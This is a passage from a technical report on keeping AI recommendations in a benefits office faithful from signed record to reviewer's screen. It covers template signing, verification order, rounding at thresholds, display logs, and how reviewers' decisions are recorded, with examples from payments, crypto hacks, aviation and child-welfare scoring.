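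The most literal approach is to sign the finished page as an image or a PDF. Later readers can then open the page as the software drew it, without needing old templates. W3C allows for signing screen images but cautions that other software may have difficulty using them. An image also takes far more storage than a short text record, and it cannot adapt its layout to a phone or supply text to screen readers. More importantly, the signature covers whatever is in the picture, so if the picture contains "0.60", the office has signed "0.60". Sporny and colleagues object that finished documents are not tied to the secured data and that nobody can redraw them from those data. The office would therefore have to sign the record as well.

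PDFs add a difficulty because a PDF is a set of drawing instructions, not a picture. In 2021, researchers found that the visible content of signed PDFs could change in 16 of the 29 viewers they tested.

The method in *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) works directly only for plain text in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Anything more elaborate needs its own precisely defined layout language. This would restrict a benefits office less than a publisher, because a score, a proposal and a caveat are all text, but some claimants will have names that can't be written in ASCII.

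Signing the data together with the template's digest is probably best for most offices. This does not require W3C's format. It adds one field to the decision record, and the display program does not draw the page if the template in use has a different digest. If an employee shortened the caveat box, the page would not appear, and somebody would notice within minutes.

### From stored record to working buttons

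Whichever signing method the office uses, the display program should build the page from the signed record, not from a description the AI writes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that when the view came from the record, language models acting as approvers caught 98% of mismatches, compared with 30% otherwise, but also refused 16% of harmless near misses.

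When the reviewer opens claim 4417, the program should work in this order:

1. **Fetch the record.** The program requests the latest record for the claim from the central store, not from a temporary copy on the reviewer's computer.
2. **Verify the signature.** It recomputes the digest from the record's canonical form and checks the signature with a public key that it already holds.
3. **Match the case.** The claim number inside the signed record must equal the number of the claim on the reviewer's screen.
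4. **Check expiry and replacement.** The program confirms that the record is still current and that no newer one exists.
5. **Render.** It draws the page in a hidden part of the window.
6. **Compute the view's digest.** The digest covers the labels and values in the order in which they appear, plus the template's digest.
7. **Write the display log.** The entry contains the record's number, the view's digest, the software version, the reviewer and the time.
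8. **Enable the buttons.** Only now does the page become visible and let the reviewer accept, change or refuse.

The application verifies the record before rendering it because an unverified record could contain anything. In its best practices for XML signatures, W3C recommends authenticating the signature before running any potentially dangerous operation on the data. Microsoft likewise tells developers to verify the signing key first, and to check that the signature covers all the data the application uses. For claim 4417, that would exclude a note somebody had added beside the signed record in the database, even if the note were accurate, because nobody had validated it.

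Checking that the record matches the case under review catches the mix-up with claim 4471. A superseded record is harder to detect because nothing in it shows that a later one has replaced it, so the program has to check the store for a newer one. If the March payslip has arrived but the model has not yet produced a new recommendation, the store has no newer record, and the program has to rely on the expiry field to reject the old one.

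The program must display the recommendation from the same copy of the record that passed the checks. If it fetched the record again to draw the page, the second copy could be different.

The view's digest covers text rather than pixels because the same page produces different pixels on different screens. Tampered display software could still log the digest of a correct page and draw a different one.

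The program keeps the page hidden until the log entry is saved to disk, a wait too short for the reviewer to notice. The W3C draft similarly hides the page until the template signals that it has finished, and shows an error message if it fails. If the computer crashes just after writing the entry, the log may contain a page that never appeared. This error is preferable because no decision can follow from it. If the program showed the page first, a reviewer might read the recommendation, lose the connection, and later decide the claim by hand, with no record of having seen it.

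The payslip may also arrive while a reviewer has the page open. The program should therefore repeat the fourth step when the reviewer presses a button, and reject the click if the recommendation has expired.

### When a check fails

| What went wrong | What the reviewer reads | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| The record is missing, has an invalid signature or belongs to another claim | "The recommendation for claim 4417 is unavailable. Reference 2290." | Security staff look up the details under the reference number |
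| The record has expired or a newer one exists | "New evidence has arrived. The system is preparing a new recommendation." | The system runs the model and the validation again |
| The template has the wrong digest or the text does not fit | "This screen cannot show the full recommendation." | The reviewer tries another device, and a developer checks the template |
| The display log cannot accept an entry | "Recommendations are temporarily unavailable." | Technical staff restore the log |

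In each case the reviewer should also learn whether to wait or to decide from the file alone. The message should leave out cryptographic details because the reviewer doesn't need them, and because W3C advises against detailed error messages about signature checks, which can help an attacker.

The program should not show the recommendation with a warning on top. If a reviewer reads "0.60" under a red banner, the number may still affect the decision, and the office would have no way of knowing whether it did.

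Warnings do make sense for another type of failure, in which a report contradicts the patient's data. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that estimates patients' risk of developing diabetes within a year and writes a report for the doctor. Software checks the report against the patient's data and displays the results in a panel, which opens by itself if a check finds a problem. In one test, the developers altered a report to describe a patient's fasting glucose as rising when the stored trend was stable. The panel showed 11 of 12 checks passing, with the false statement next to the correct one, and buttons to accept or override. The doctor can judge such a disagreement because both statements come from known sources, whereas the source of a text with an invalid signature is unknown.

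### Rules for a faithful view

All eight steps can succeed and the page can still show "0.60" if the signed template produces it, so the template needs its own rules.

If two records differ in anything that could affect the decision, the reviewer must be able to see that difference. For example, the screen must show scores of 0.596 and 0.604 as different values. Printing a unique record number at the top of each page is not enough, because it doesn't help the reviewer tell the scores apart.

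*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a record format that must distinguish unavailable values from measured ones and give a reason for each absence. Software may not replace a missing value with zero. This rule might have exposed the false zeros behind Allegheny County's child-welfare scores. The W3C draft is more lenient and lets software leave a field blank if the template points to a value that does not exist. A blank caveat box could then mean either that there are no caveats or that the caveat failed to load. The benefits office should print "No caveats" when there are none, so that a blank box always signals a fault.

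*The display must show every caveat in full.* Scheibelhofer requires a display to show everything the user will sign, or else to reject the document or at least warn the user. A browser can report the heights of a text and its box, so the program can compare them before it enables the buttons. If the text is too long, the box should grow. Scheibelhofer also considered forcing users to go through every part of a document but, given that a boss may sign the same papers repeatedly, suggested that being able to read everything might be enough. That seems right for long reasons, which can sit further down the page. The caveat belongs next to the proposal, where the reviewer sees it without clicking or scrolling.

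*Rounding may not cross a threshold.* For a score $s$ and a threshold $t$, the displayed number must fall on the same side as the stored one:

$$s < t \iff \text{round}(s) < t$$

With $s = 0.596$ and $t = 0.600$, rounding $s$ to two decimal places gives 0.60, which is not below 0.600, so the display breaks the rule. Showing three decimal places gives 0.596, which satisfies it.

Adding a decimal place is not always enough. The diabetes system classes a patient as medium-risk from 0.035 and as high-risk from 0.056. A patient at 0.0557 is medium-risk, but rounding to three decimal places would show 0.056, which is high-risk. The software would have to add digits until the displayed score falls on the correct side of the threshold. The benefits office stores its scores with three decimal places, so it can show all three. It should also print the threshold beside the score, because a new employee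 may not know it.

*AI-written free text carries a label.* Validation can check a score much more thoroughly than a paragraph of reasons, so the page should mark that paragraph as AI-written and keep it apart from facts in the claimant's file. The hospital system similarly places the patient's original records below the AI's report. Those records come straight from the database, so no language model can paraphrase them. The display program should also insert AI-written text as plain text, so that stray web code in the paragraph cannot change the rest of the page.

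Every place the score appears, such as a list of open claims and the claim itself, should use the same stored value. Shueh and colleagues save each patient's score once and reuse it in the overview, the report and the checks.

Applied to claim 4417, the rules change most of the page:

| Part of the page | Faulty view | Faithful view |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Claim 4417 | Claim 4417, with the record's number and expiry condition |
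| Score | 0.60 | 0.596 (refusal starts at 0.600) |
| Proposal | Ask for more evidence | Ask for more evidence |
| Caveat | The first half of a sentence | The March payslip is missing. |
| Reasons | A paragraph of unknown origin | The same paragraph, marked "Written by the AI" |

An office can test the rounding rule on every possible score, because a program can quickly render all 1,001 and compare each page with the threshold. Under the old template, the four scores from 0.596 to 0.599 would fail, and 0.595 might too, depending on how the software rounds halves. Spot checks are less reliable, since a tester who tried 100 scores at random would miss all four of those scores about two times in three.

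### How payments already do this

European banks have worked under a similar requirement for years. It is known as *dynamic linking* and appears in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains technical rules for online payments. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid, so if a customer approves €40 to a bookshop, the same code cannot authorise €400. Banks must also protect the integrity of the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. The rules do not prescribe a technology, but a recital (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) includes one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible ways to produce the code.

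A benefits office could copy this by making each decision valid only for one record and one view, identified by their digests. If a new recommendation replaced the old one before the letter went out, the old approval would no longer be valid.

A faithful display matters even more in the benefits office than at the bank. A payer usually knows the right amount before the bank shows it and can spot a wrong one, but the reviewer of claim 4417 learns the score from the screen and has nothing to compare it with.

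The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament has tentatively scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the package would apply only from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Until then, banks have to follow the existing rules.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) applies the same principle in the web browser. A shop's website passes the payee, amount and currency to the browser, which shows them in its own window. The customer confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and their device signs the payment details together with a single-use value from the bank. When the bank checks the signature, it learns who confirmed the payment and which details the browser displayed.

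The main addition in Secure Payment Confirmation is that the browser shows the customer the amount. With the ordinary web standard for signing in by fingerprint or security key, a bank could already include the amount in the data that the device signs, but that standard doesn't require the browser to show it. Neither a malicious website nor a malicious script on a legitimate one can bypass the browser's window, although the bank still has to trust the browser.

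The specification is in use but unfinished. The version of 2 July 2026 is a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a late stage of W3C's process, and it needs two independent implementations that work together before it can advance. It still lists 1 August 2023 as the earliest date for the next stage. In February 2026, a developer of Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome and several other browsers, told W3C's Jacobs (2026) that an added security feature, signing keys tied to a single device, had fully launched in the desktop browser. A later addition, which lets websites check in advance what the browser supports, will exist only in Chromium browsers for the foreseeable future, according to the developers' notice *Intent to Prototype*.

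The benefits office cannot use Secure Payment Confirmation for its own decisions. The browser's window has fields for a payee and an amount, but none for a caveat about a missing payslip.

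## Checking the display software and proving what was on the screen

In the benefits office, a single program checks the signed record, draws the page and writes the display log. If someone alters that program, the reviewer can see a page that differs from the signed record even though the signature is valid and the log appears correct.

A fault of this kind led to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit, a Dubai exchange, used Safe{Wallet}, an outside supplier's web-based wallet that requires several people to approve each transfer with their own keys. FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft to about 21 February 2025. Six days later, Bybit (2025) published the first forensic findings, which were that attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to get into the wallet's infrastructure and had deceived the signers into approving a malicious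 transaction. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers' screens showed a legitimate transfer while they approved a different one with their keys. The thieves had converted all of the money into ordinary currency by September, according to MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea.

The signatures on the transfer were genuine, and Bybit said its own systems were intact. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said outside reviewers had found no vulnerability in the source code of the wallet's web page. So a careful audit of that code would probably have found nothing, because the signers' browsers ran different code.

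The signers may not have been able to tell that anything was wrong, even though they had hardware wallets, small devices that keep a signing key away from the computer. An analyst quoted by Communications of the ACM said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. The security firm Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written before the forensic findings came out, points out that such devices did not display the full meaning of what a person was signing. These accounts can both be true, and telling people to check the device does little good if they cannot understand what it displays.

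Adding approvers does not solve this either. The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million in July 2024 from a wallet that needed four approvals, three of them from its own staff. According to MSMT, investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three staff devices, and security researchers suspect that the attackers altered the underlying request. A second reviewer of claim 4417 in the benefits office would also have read "0.60".

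### Checking the code that the browser runs

Many office systems run in a web browser, which downloads the display program from a server when someone opens the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and confirms which site the browser has reached. It does not prove that the site is sending the code its developers published, as the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (2026) explains.

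Browsers already offer a partial remedy. A web page can give a digest for each script it loads, and the browser refuses any script that does not match. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox 145 lets a site block every script that lacks such a digest. Such checks would protect the benefits office if somebody tampered with a charting tool the page loads from another company. But the digests come from the office's own server, so an intruder who controls that server can replace both a script and its digest.

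WEBCAT, a tool from the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation, moves the list out of the server's control. A site's developers sign a manifest that describes every file in a release. A public register holds a fingerprint of each participating site's rules on who may sign. WEBCAT's browser extension regularly downloads a copy of the register and checks each page against the signed manifest. If a file differs, the extension blocks the page and shows a warning. The foundation built WEBCAT partly for SecureDrop, its system for sending documents to journalists, because a compromised server could otherwise send altered encryption code to a source.

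In August 2026 WEBCAT was still an alpha version for Firefox, and the Ethereum Foundation's grant was paying for an independent security audit and research into Chrome support. The extension's page, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, calls it experimental and lists 32 users.

A broader proposal, WAICT (Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency), would build similar checks into browsers. Participating sites would have to enter each manifest in a public log, and the browser would reject any code not in the log. Without the log, a dishonest server could send altered code to one chosen person with little risk that anyone would notice. Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues (2026) compare this with app stores, which already make sure that everyone gets the same app and that nobody modifies it without permission. WAICT's developers want to provide the same protection without a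 central store.

Cloudflare's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* describes WAICT as a W3C-backed effort. In May, Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced an early prototype that users of Firefox's test version can switch on. In July, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) still referred to a prototype and a draft specification.

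With either system, people have to trust the browser and whoever holds the release-signing keys. The Bybit attackers got in with a developer's credentials. If credentials like those also give access to the signing key, attackers can produce a valid manifest for an altered page. A public log would preserve that manifest for investigators, but the page would still load. Somebody also has to read the published code to catch faults in the official release. In the benefits office, the template that rounded scores to two decimal places was part of that release, so both systems would have accepted it.

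The benefits office controls its own computers, so it does not have to wait for browser makers. Its IT department can install the display program as a signed application and block unsigned ones. If the build process gives identical files every time, the supplier and an outside firm can each build the program from the same source code and compare the digests of the results. Matching digests show that nobody tampered with just one of the builds. The office then has to trust its IT administrators, so the people who can change the program should not also be able to approve its release.

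### A second display

A second display can reveal a fault in the first if it gets the recommendation independently. For claim 4417, a phone app could fetch the signed record, check the signature with its own copy of the public key, and show the claim number, score, proposal and caveat. Both screens would show the same error if the app received finished text from the first program, or if both used the two-decimal template.

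The office has to trust that the two displays do not share a fault and that somebody compares them. The second condition is less likely to hold, because a reviewer who handles forty claims a day and never finds a difference will soon stop looking at the phone.

People get bored with routine checks, so it is better to have a separate program do them. The program reads the text on the reviewer's page, compares it with the signed record and locks the buttons if they differ. It would have caught "0.60" immediately, since the record contains 0.596. A different team should write the program. It still relies on the operating system to give it the same page that appears on the monitor.

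Comparing by eye makes more sense for rare and dangerous actions. For example, a nurse could confirm an unusually high dose on the infusion pump's own screen, if the pump received the signed order directly and not through the ward computer.

### Protected screens and readable transactions

A hardware wallet is a second display with extra protection. It has its own screen and software, so malicious code on the computer can send it a transaction but should not be able to draw on its screen. This helps only if the device can describe the transaction in plain words. Raw transactions on Ethereum, a shared ledger for digital money and contracts, are accurate but unreadable to most people. Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called *blind signing*.

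ERC-7730 is an open format that addresses this. A service's developers write a descriptor, a small file that labels the parts of a raw transaction, such as the recipient and the amount. They publish it in a register, and wallets use it to show the transaction in plain language. The device maker Ledger started the work in 2023 and stresses that the format never changes the transaction and only adds a display layer, which the signing device verifies. Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing* that a working group launched the format on 12 May 2026, with the Ethereum Foundation as the register's steward.

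The descriptor is separate from the transaction it accompanies, so the format can cover services that already exist, but a false descriptor could make a harmful transaction look harmless. Independent reviewers can therefore vouch for descriptors, and each wallet's developers decide which reviewers to trust. Trezor (2026), another device maker, goes too far in telling customers that they now know "with certainty" what they are signing. Customers see a description of the transaction, and they rely on the descriptor's author, its reviewers and the device maker for its accuracy.

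Descriptor coverage is growing but incomplete. According to Bankless' *Ethereum's Fix for Blind Signing*, more than 40 services had published descriptors by the week of the launch, and Ledger's devices already supported them. If a service has no descriptor, Trezor's device shows a blind-signing warning instead.

Readable transactions and checkable web code protect against different faults. According to Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum*, from one of the contributors, users cannot read what they are about to sign even when the source code is open and verified. A clear description on a web page does not protect them either if somebody has altered the page.

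The benefits office has less use for this format because its records are already words and ordinary numbers. Its nearest equivalent to a descriptor is the signed template. A protected screen could easily show "0.596 (refusal starts at 0.600)" and the sentence about the payslip, but a paragraph of reasons would take a lot of scrolling.

| Defence | Whom or what the organisation must trust | Status in 2026 | Where it fits |
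|---|---|---|---|
| Published and checkable web code | The holders of the release keys, the browser, and whoever reviews the code | WEBCAT is an alpha version and WAICT a prototype. Signed desktop applications are in ordinary use. | Offices and hospitals, with installed applications for now |
| Second independent display | The separation of the two systems, and the person or program that compares them | Organisations can build one with existing tools | A checking program in offices, a second screen for dangerous hospital orders |
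| Hardware-protected screen | The device's maker and its software | On sale for cryptocurrency | Large or irreversible payments |
| Readable format such as ERC-7730 | The descriptor's author and reviewers, and the wallet | Launched as an open standard in May, with partial coverage | Cryptocurrency payments, together with a protected screen |

An installed application and a separate checking program would be a sensible choice for the benefits office. Giving every reviewer a protected device would be expensive and would mostly guard against attackers who have easier targets. A payment firm should use protected devices, because one click there can move millions.

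### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the claimant appeals a year later and asks what the reviewer saw. The office could answer from the display log, the stored digest of the view, a screenshot, or a *re-rendering*, in which somebody runs an archived copy of the display software on the stored record to redraw the page.

The storage needed is easy to estimate. If the office displays 500 recommendations on each of 250 working days, it must account for 125,000 views a year. The table is based on assumed sizes of 500 bytes for a log entry, 32 bytes for a digest and 300 kilobytes for a screenshot.

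| Evidence | Storage per year | Privacy | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display log | About 63 megabytes | Identifies the reviewer and the claim | Establishes which record the software displayed, when, to whom and in which version, but not how the page looked |
| View digest | 4 megabytes | Unreadable, though someone can test guesses against it | Confirms or rules out a proposed version of the text |
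| Screenshot | 37.5 gigabytes | Contains the claimant's details and anything else on the screen | Preserves the appearance, including cut-off text |
| Re-rendering | One copy of each software version, besides the records | Adds no personal data | Recovers what the archived software draws from the record |

Even the screenshots would fit on a memory stick, so storage should not decide the matter in an office of this size.

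The log, the digest and the archived software work best together. For claim 4417, the log gives the software version and the template. An auditor runs that version on the signed record, gets a page with "0.60", and computes its digest. If that digest matches the stored one, the software logged a page with exactly that text. If the office has lost the old software but still has the template's digest and knows the labels, the auditor can compute the digests of a page with "0.60" and one with "0.596" and see which matches the stored digest.

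The cut-off caveat is harder to prove. The view's digest covers all the text that the program put in the box, including the half of the sentence that wasn't visible, so it would be the same whether or not the reviewer could read that half. A screenshot would show the cut, as would re-rendering the view in a window of the same size. The log should therefore also record the window size, the zoom level and how far the reviewer scrolled.

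A more serious weakness is that re-rendering from the official archive will produce the unaltered page even if an intruder sent altered code to the reviewer's browser, as happened to Bybit's signers. The digest offers no protection if the altered program wrote it. A screenshot is better evidence, but only if a separate tool took it, because an altered display program could also supply a picture of the unaltered page. The tool should store each screenshot's digest in the signed chain of records, since images are easy to edit.

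Screenshots are also the most intrusive option. They can capture another claimant's name or a private message from a colleague, and reviewers may reasonably feel that the office is watching them. The office could take screenshots only for decisions that are hard to reverse, crop them to the recommendation, and delete them once the appeal deadline has passed. It could still keep the log, the digest and the old software for every claim.

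### What pilots and sailors saw

Aviation investigators know the difference between recording a system's data and recording its displays. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which made the speed readings unreliable, and the autopilot had switched off. The flight data recorder stored the main flight data displayed on the left side of the cockpit, as the rules required, but the co-pilot who flew for most of the last minutes was sitting on the right. The recorder also did not store the position of the flight director bars, the lines on the display that show a pilot which way to steer.

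The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had trouble working out what guidance those bars had given when they reappeared. In 2011 it recommended that regulators require recording of the bars and the right-hand displays. It also asked for a camera to film the whole instrument panel, with very strict rules to keep the images confidential.

The flight director bars have a close parallel in office software. Display programs often add symbols that are not in any record, such as an amber triangle computed at the moment of display and shown beside a score close to the threshold. The reviewer may pay more attention to the triangle than to the number. If the stored view includes only the score and the text, an auditor will not learn that the triangle was there, so the view's digest should also cover such symbols.

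Even a perfect record of the display would not show how the reviewer understood it. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the data recorded by the ship's combat system showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that under stress the crew may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

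An operator's console showed the correct altitude as a number, but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, the frightened operator had to remember the last reading and compare it with the current one.

The benefits office should therefore record the score in its log as "displayed", never as "seen" or "understood". A reviewer who expects a refusal could glance at a correctly displayed 0.596 and remember it as 0.6.

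### What stored scores revealed in Allegheny County

Researchers can learn a good deal about how people respond to a screen from records of what it showed, if they also know what it should have shown. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries made the child-welfare tool show some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues had both the displayed and the correct scores.

The tool estimated the risk of placement outside the home and the risk of another call later for every child named in a call. It displayed the highest of these scores, from 1 to 20. A placement score of 18 or more marked the call for mandatory investigation. The researchers used calls from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was in use, and from August 2016 to December 2017, when it was. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required staff to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation.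 That left 11,802 calls, with 27,575 records of individual children.

They then looked for signs that staff simply followed the screen. If staff had done so, the correct score would make no difference among calls with the same displayed score:

$$P(\text{investigate} \mid \text{displayed} = d,\ \text{correct} = c) = P(\text{investigate} \mid \text{displayed} = d)$$

Staff did correct for wrong scores, most clearly when the displayed score was too low. Among calls that should have been marked as mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly held back from investigating only when the displayed score was in the top range.

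Staff still took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch but chose different calls. Among calls with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The later visits to families suggest that the decisions to depart from the displayed score were good. Among investigated calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those where the displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the others.

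The data do not establish that staff noticed the errors. The county's files still held the facts behind the false zeros, and staff may have given those facts their usual weight. The wrong scores were not assigned at random, so the affected calls may have differed in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial of wrong scores would have been unethical, and that these employees had learned to decide without a score, whereas newer staff might rely on one more. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded staff not to open the files.

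This historical result concerns experienced staff and a bare number from a statistical model, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers in 2026 treat a fluent paragraph of AI-written reasons. But any office can use the same method if it stores the displayed score and can recompute the correct one.

A score recomputed from today's file can differ from the displayed one even when the software worked perfectly, because the file may have changed since. Some of the differences in Allegheny County came from such changes rather than from the fault. Information about a family changes as a case develops, and the file may later identify a different person as the perpetrator. The researchers thought that this had little effect on the scores. For claim 4417, the office should recompute the score from the documents the model received at the time, without the payslip that arrived later.

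## Recording what the reviewer decided

Besides proving which page it displayed for claim 4417, the office has to record what the reviewer did next. A single "approved" flag is the simplest way, but on this claim it would be ambiguous. It could mean that the reviewer approved the recommendation, in which case the claimant gets a letter asking for more evidence, or that the reviewer approved the claim, in which case the claimant gets money.

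### Six outcomes

Six outcomes cover most of what can happen to a recommendation:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example for claim 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The reviewer decides exactly as proposed | The office asks for more evidence |
| Accepted with edits | The reviewer keeps the proposal and changes its details | The office asks for the March payslip only and allows four weeks instead of two |
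| Replaced | The reviewer makes a different decision | The office grants the claim |
| Rejected | The reviewer sets the recommendation aside without deciding the claim | The reasons describe another claimant, so a colleague will decide without the AI |
| Deferred | The reviewer postpones the decision to a date or event | The reviewer waits for the claimant to return a call |
| No response | Nobody acts before the recommendation expires | The payslip arrives while the claim is still in the queue |

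The final decision on the claim needs a separate field, because a reviewer can reject a recommendation and a colleague can later grant the claim. A deferral followed by an acceptance produces two entries, one for each.

Software can often work out the outcome without asking the reviewer, which prevents the reviewer from making an override look smaller by calling it an edit. For example, if the AI recommended asking for more evidence and the reviewer clicks "grant", the outcome is "replaced". For a drafted letter, the software can work out the outcome only if the office has kept the AI's first draft.

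Recording different decisions under one category produces misleading statistics. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a July 2025 study, examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times and users overrode it 742 times, or about 60%. In 650 of those overrides, the user's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These users were postponing the decision, so the override rate is misleading as a measure of distrust. They did this even though the alert had a separate "remind me next visit" option, which users chose another 182 times. Only 92 overrides, about 7% of all alerts, had some other reason.

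Leaving out "no response" also distorts the figures. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, and reviewers accept 40, override 10 and never open the other 50. An office that counts only the answered ones would report that its staff accepted 80% of recommendations, although they accepted only 40% of the full 100.

### The entry for claim 4417

Suppose the office has repaired its template, so the page shows the full score and caveat. The reviewer reads that the March payslip is missing, finds a letter in the file from the employer stating the March earnings, and grants the claim.

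| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision record | The number and digest of the signed recommendation |
| Displayed view | The digest of the page with "0.596 (refusal starts at 0.600)" and the caveat |
| Reviewer | Staff number 318 |
| Authority | May grant claims without a second signature, under the staff list of 1 April 2026 |
| Outcome | Replaced |
| Final decision | Grant the claim |
| Reason | "Employer's letter of 2 April gives the March earnings. Payslip not needed." The letter's digest is attached. |
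| Time opened | 20 April 2026, 10:02:14 |
| Time decided | 20 April 2026, 10:09:40 |
| Corrections | None |

The letter's digest makes the reason more useful because a developer can compare it with the decision record, which already lists a digest for every document the model received. If the letter's digest is listed, the model received the letter but failed to account for it. If it isn't, the letter never reached the model, and the developer should check the software that collects the documents.

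The entry has to state the authority the reviewer had on the day of the decision. Staff change jobs, so an auditor who looks up reviewer number 318 a year later may find a team leader with wider powers or someone who no longer works there.

On 21 April the reviewer notices that the letter is dated 3 April. The reviewer should correct this by adding a second entry that points to the first, states the correct date, and has its own time and signature, leaving the first entry unchanged. The judge in Mississippi did something closer to the opposite when he replaced his order under the original's filing date. If the reviewer had changed their mind about granting the claim, the office should record that as a new decision, not as a correction.

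### Signing under the reviewer's own credential

The validation service's signature authenticates the recommendation but not anything the reviewer did, so the reviewer needs a separate key, for example on a smart card unlocked with a PIN. When the reviewer presses "grant", the software assembles the entry, shows the decision and the reason on a short confirmation page, and writes the entry in canonical form. The card then signs the entry's digest.

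The entry contains the digests of the recommendation and the displayed view, so the signature covers them too. If someone copied the signature to an entry for claim 4471, or to one for a page that showed "0.60", it would fail the check.

A simpler method is to let the office's server sign for whoever is logged in. That signature shows only that the server had number 318 recorded as logged in at the time, and an administrator could produce the same entry without the reviewer. I think ruling this method out for deferrals would be too strict, but a grant or a refusal should be signed with the card.

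US law has required something similar for decades in the records of drug and device makers. Section 11.70 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each electronic signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can cut out, copy or move the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". FindLaw's *Signature/record linking* (2025) gives the same wording as of January 2025. The section does not prescribe a technology, so a well-guarded database could satisfy it. The reviewer's card gives stronger protection because even the database's administrator cannot move the signature unnoticed.

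The neighbouring section 11.50 requires the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. All of these must also appear on screen and on printouts. The meaning matters when an AI is involved because "I checked the AI's text" and "I decided this claim" are different statements. Under State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), human review is complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is factually correct, appropriate for use and something they will stand behind. That suits a text the reviewer accepts, but the reviewer of claim 4417 replaced the recommendation and could not honestly sign it. The office's wording should therefore refer to the decision, as in "I decided to grant claim 4417 for the reason given."

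If nobody responds to a recommendation, there is no reviewer to sign the entry, so the software should write it and sign it with its own key.

### Three existing formats

Hospitals already exchange a small version of this entry. CDS Hooks, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, lets a hospital's record system request advice from an outside service, which replies with "cards" containing suggestions. A feedback message can then inform the service what the clinician did with a card. For claim 4417, with a shortened identifier, the core of that message would be:

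```
{"card": "4417-a",
 "outcome": "overridden",
 "overrideReason": {"userComment": "Employer's letter gives March earnings"},
 "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-04-20T10:09:40Z"}
```

Nothing in the message shows that the reviewer granted the claim, and it has no field for the reviewer or the displayed page. The only permitted outcomes are "accepted" and "overridden". The reason is optional, but HL7's *CDSHooksFeedback* requires any reason given to contain a code or a comment. When a clinician ignores a card, the hospital sends nothing, partly because the clinician may still act on it later.

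Even a record marked "accepted" may not show what the reviewer decided. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, described services that suggest a broad category of diagnosis, from which the clinician picks a specific one. The HL7 message reports only the identifier of the broad suggestion. Strickland asked for an extra field, but the published format still has only the identifier. The message is meant to help services improve their advice, and a hospital can keep the clinician's name and the final order in its own system. A benefits office that used the message as its whole record would have much less information.

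Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a record that preserves the reviewer's steps. In their invented example, AI agents argue over whether a broken air-conditioning unit has a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage, and the sensor is slightly ahead. The reviewer rejects one argument because the service bulletin it relies on covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, and this unit's ends in 2407. The reviewer then adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor had not helped. The system recalculates, the linkage comes out ahead, and the reviewer authorises that answer. The record lists these three steps as numbered events, each with the reviewer's identity, an action and a reason, and it keeps the rejected argument.

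On claim 4417, the same format would show that the reviewer disputed the need for the payslip, added the employer's letter and authorised the grant, which is far more informative than "overridden". The office could also count which kinds of AI argument its reviewers reject most often. But the events in the example have no times, and the existing software overwrites an argument when somebody edits it twice. Akhtar and Freeman propose a log that only allows additions, but they have not yet built it.

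Accountants often have to sign a figure while parts of the evidence remain doubtful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the accountant records an estimate before seeing the AI's advice, reads the advice with its sources, answers questions about any disagreement with it, and signs a conclusion. Whenever the record marks a claim as contested or unsupported, the accountant must address it, accept it with a reason, or withhold the decision. For claim 4417, the missing payslip would be such an item, and the employer's letter would address it.

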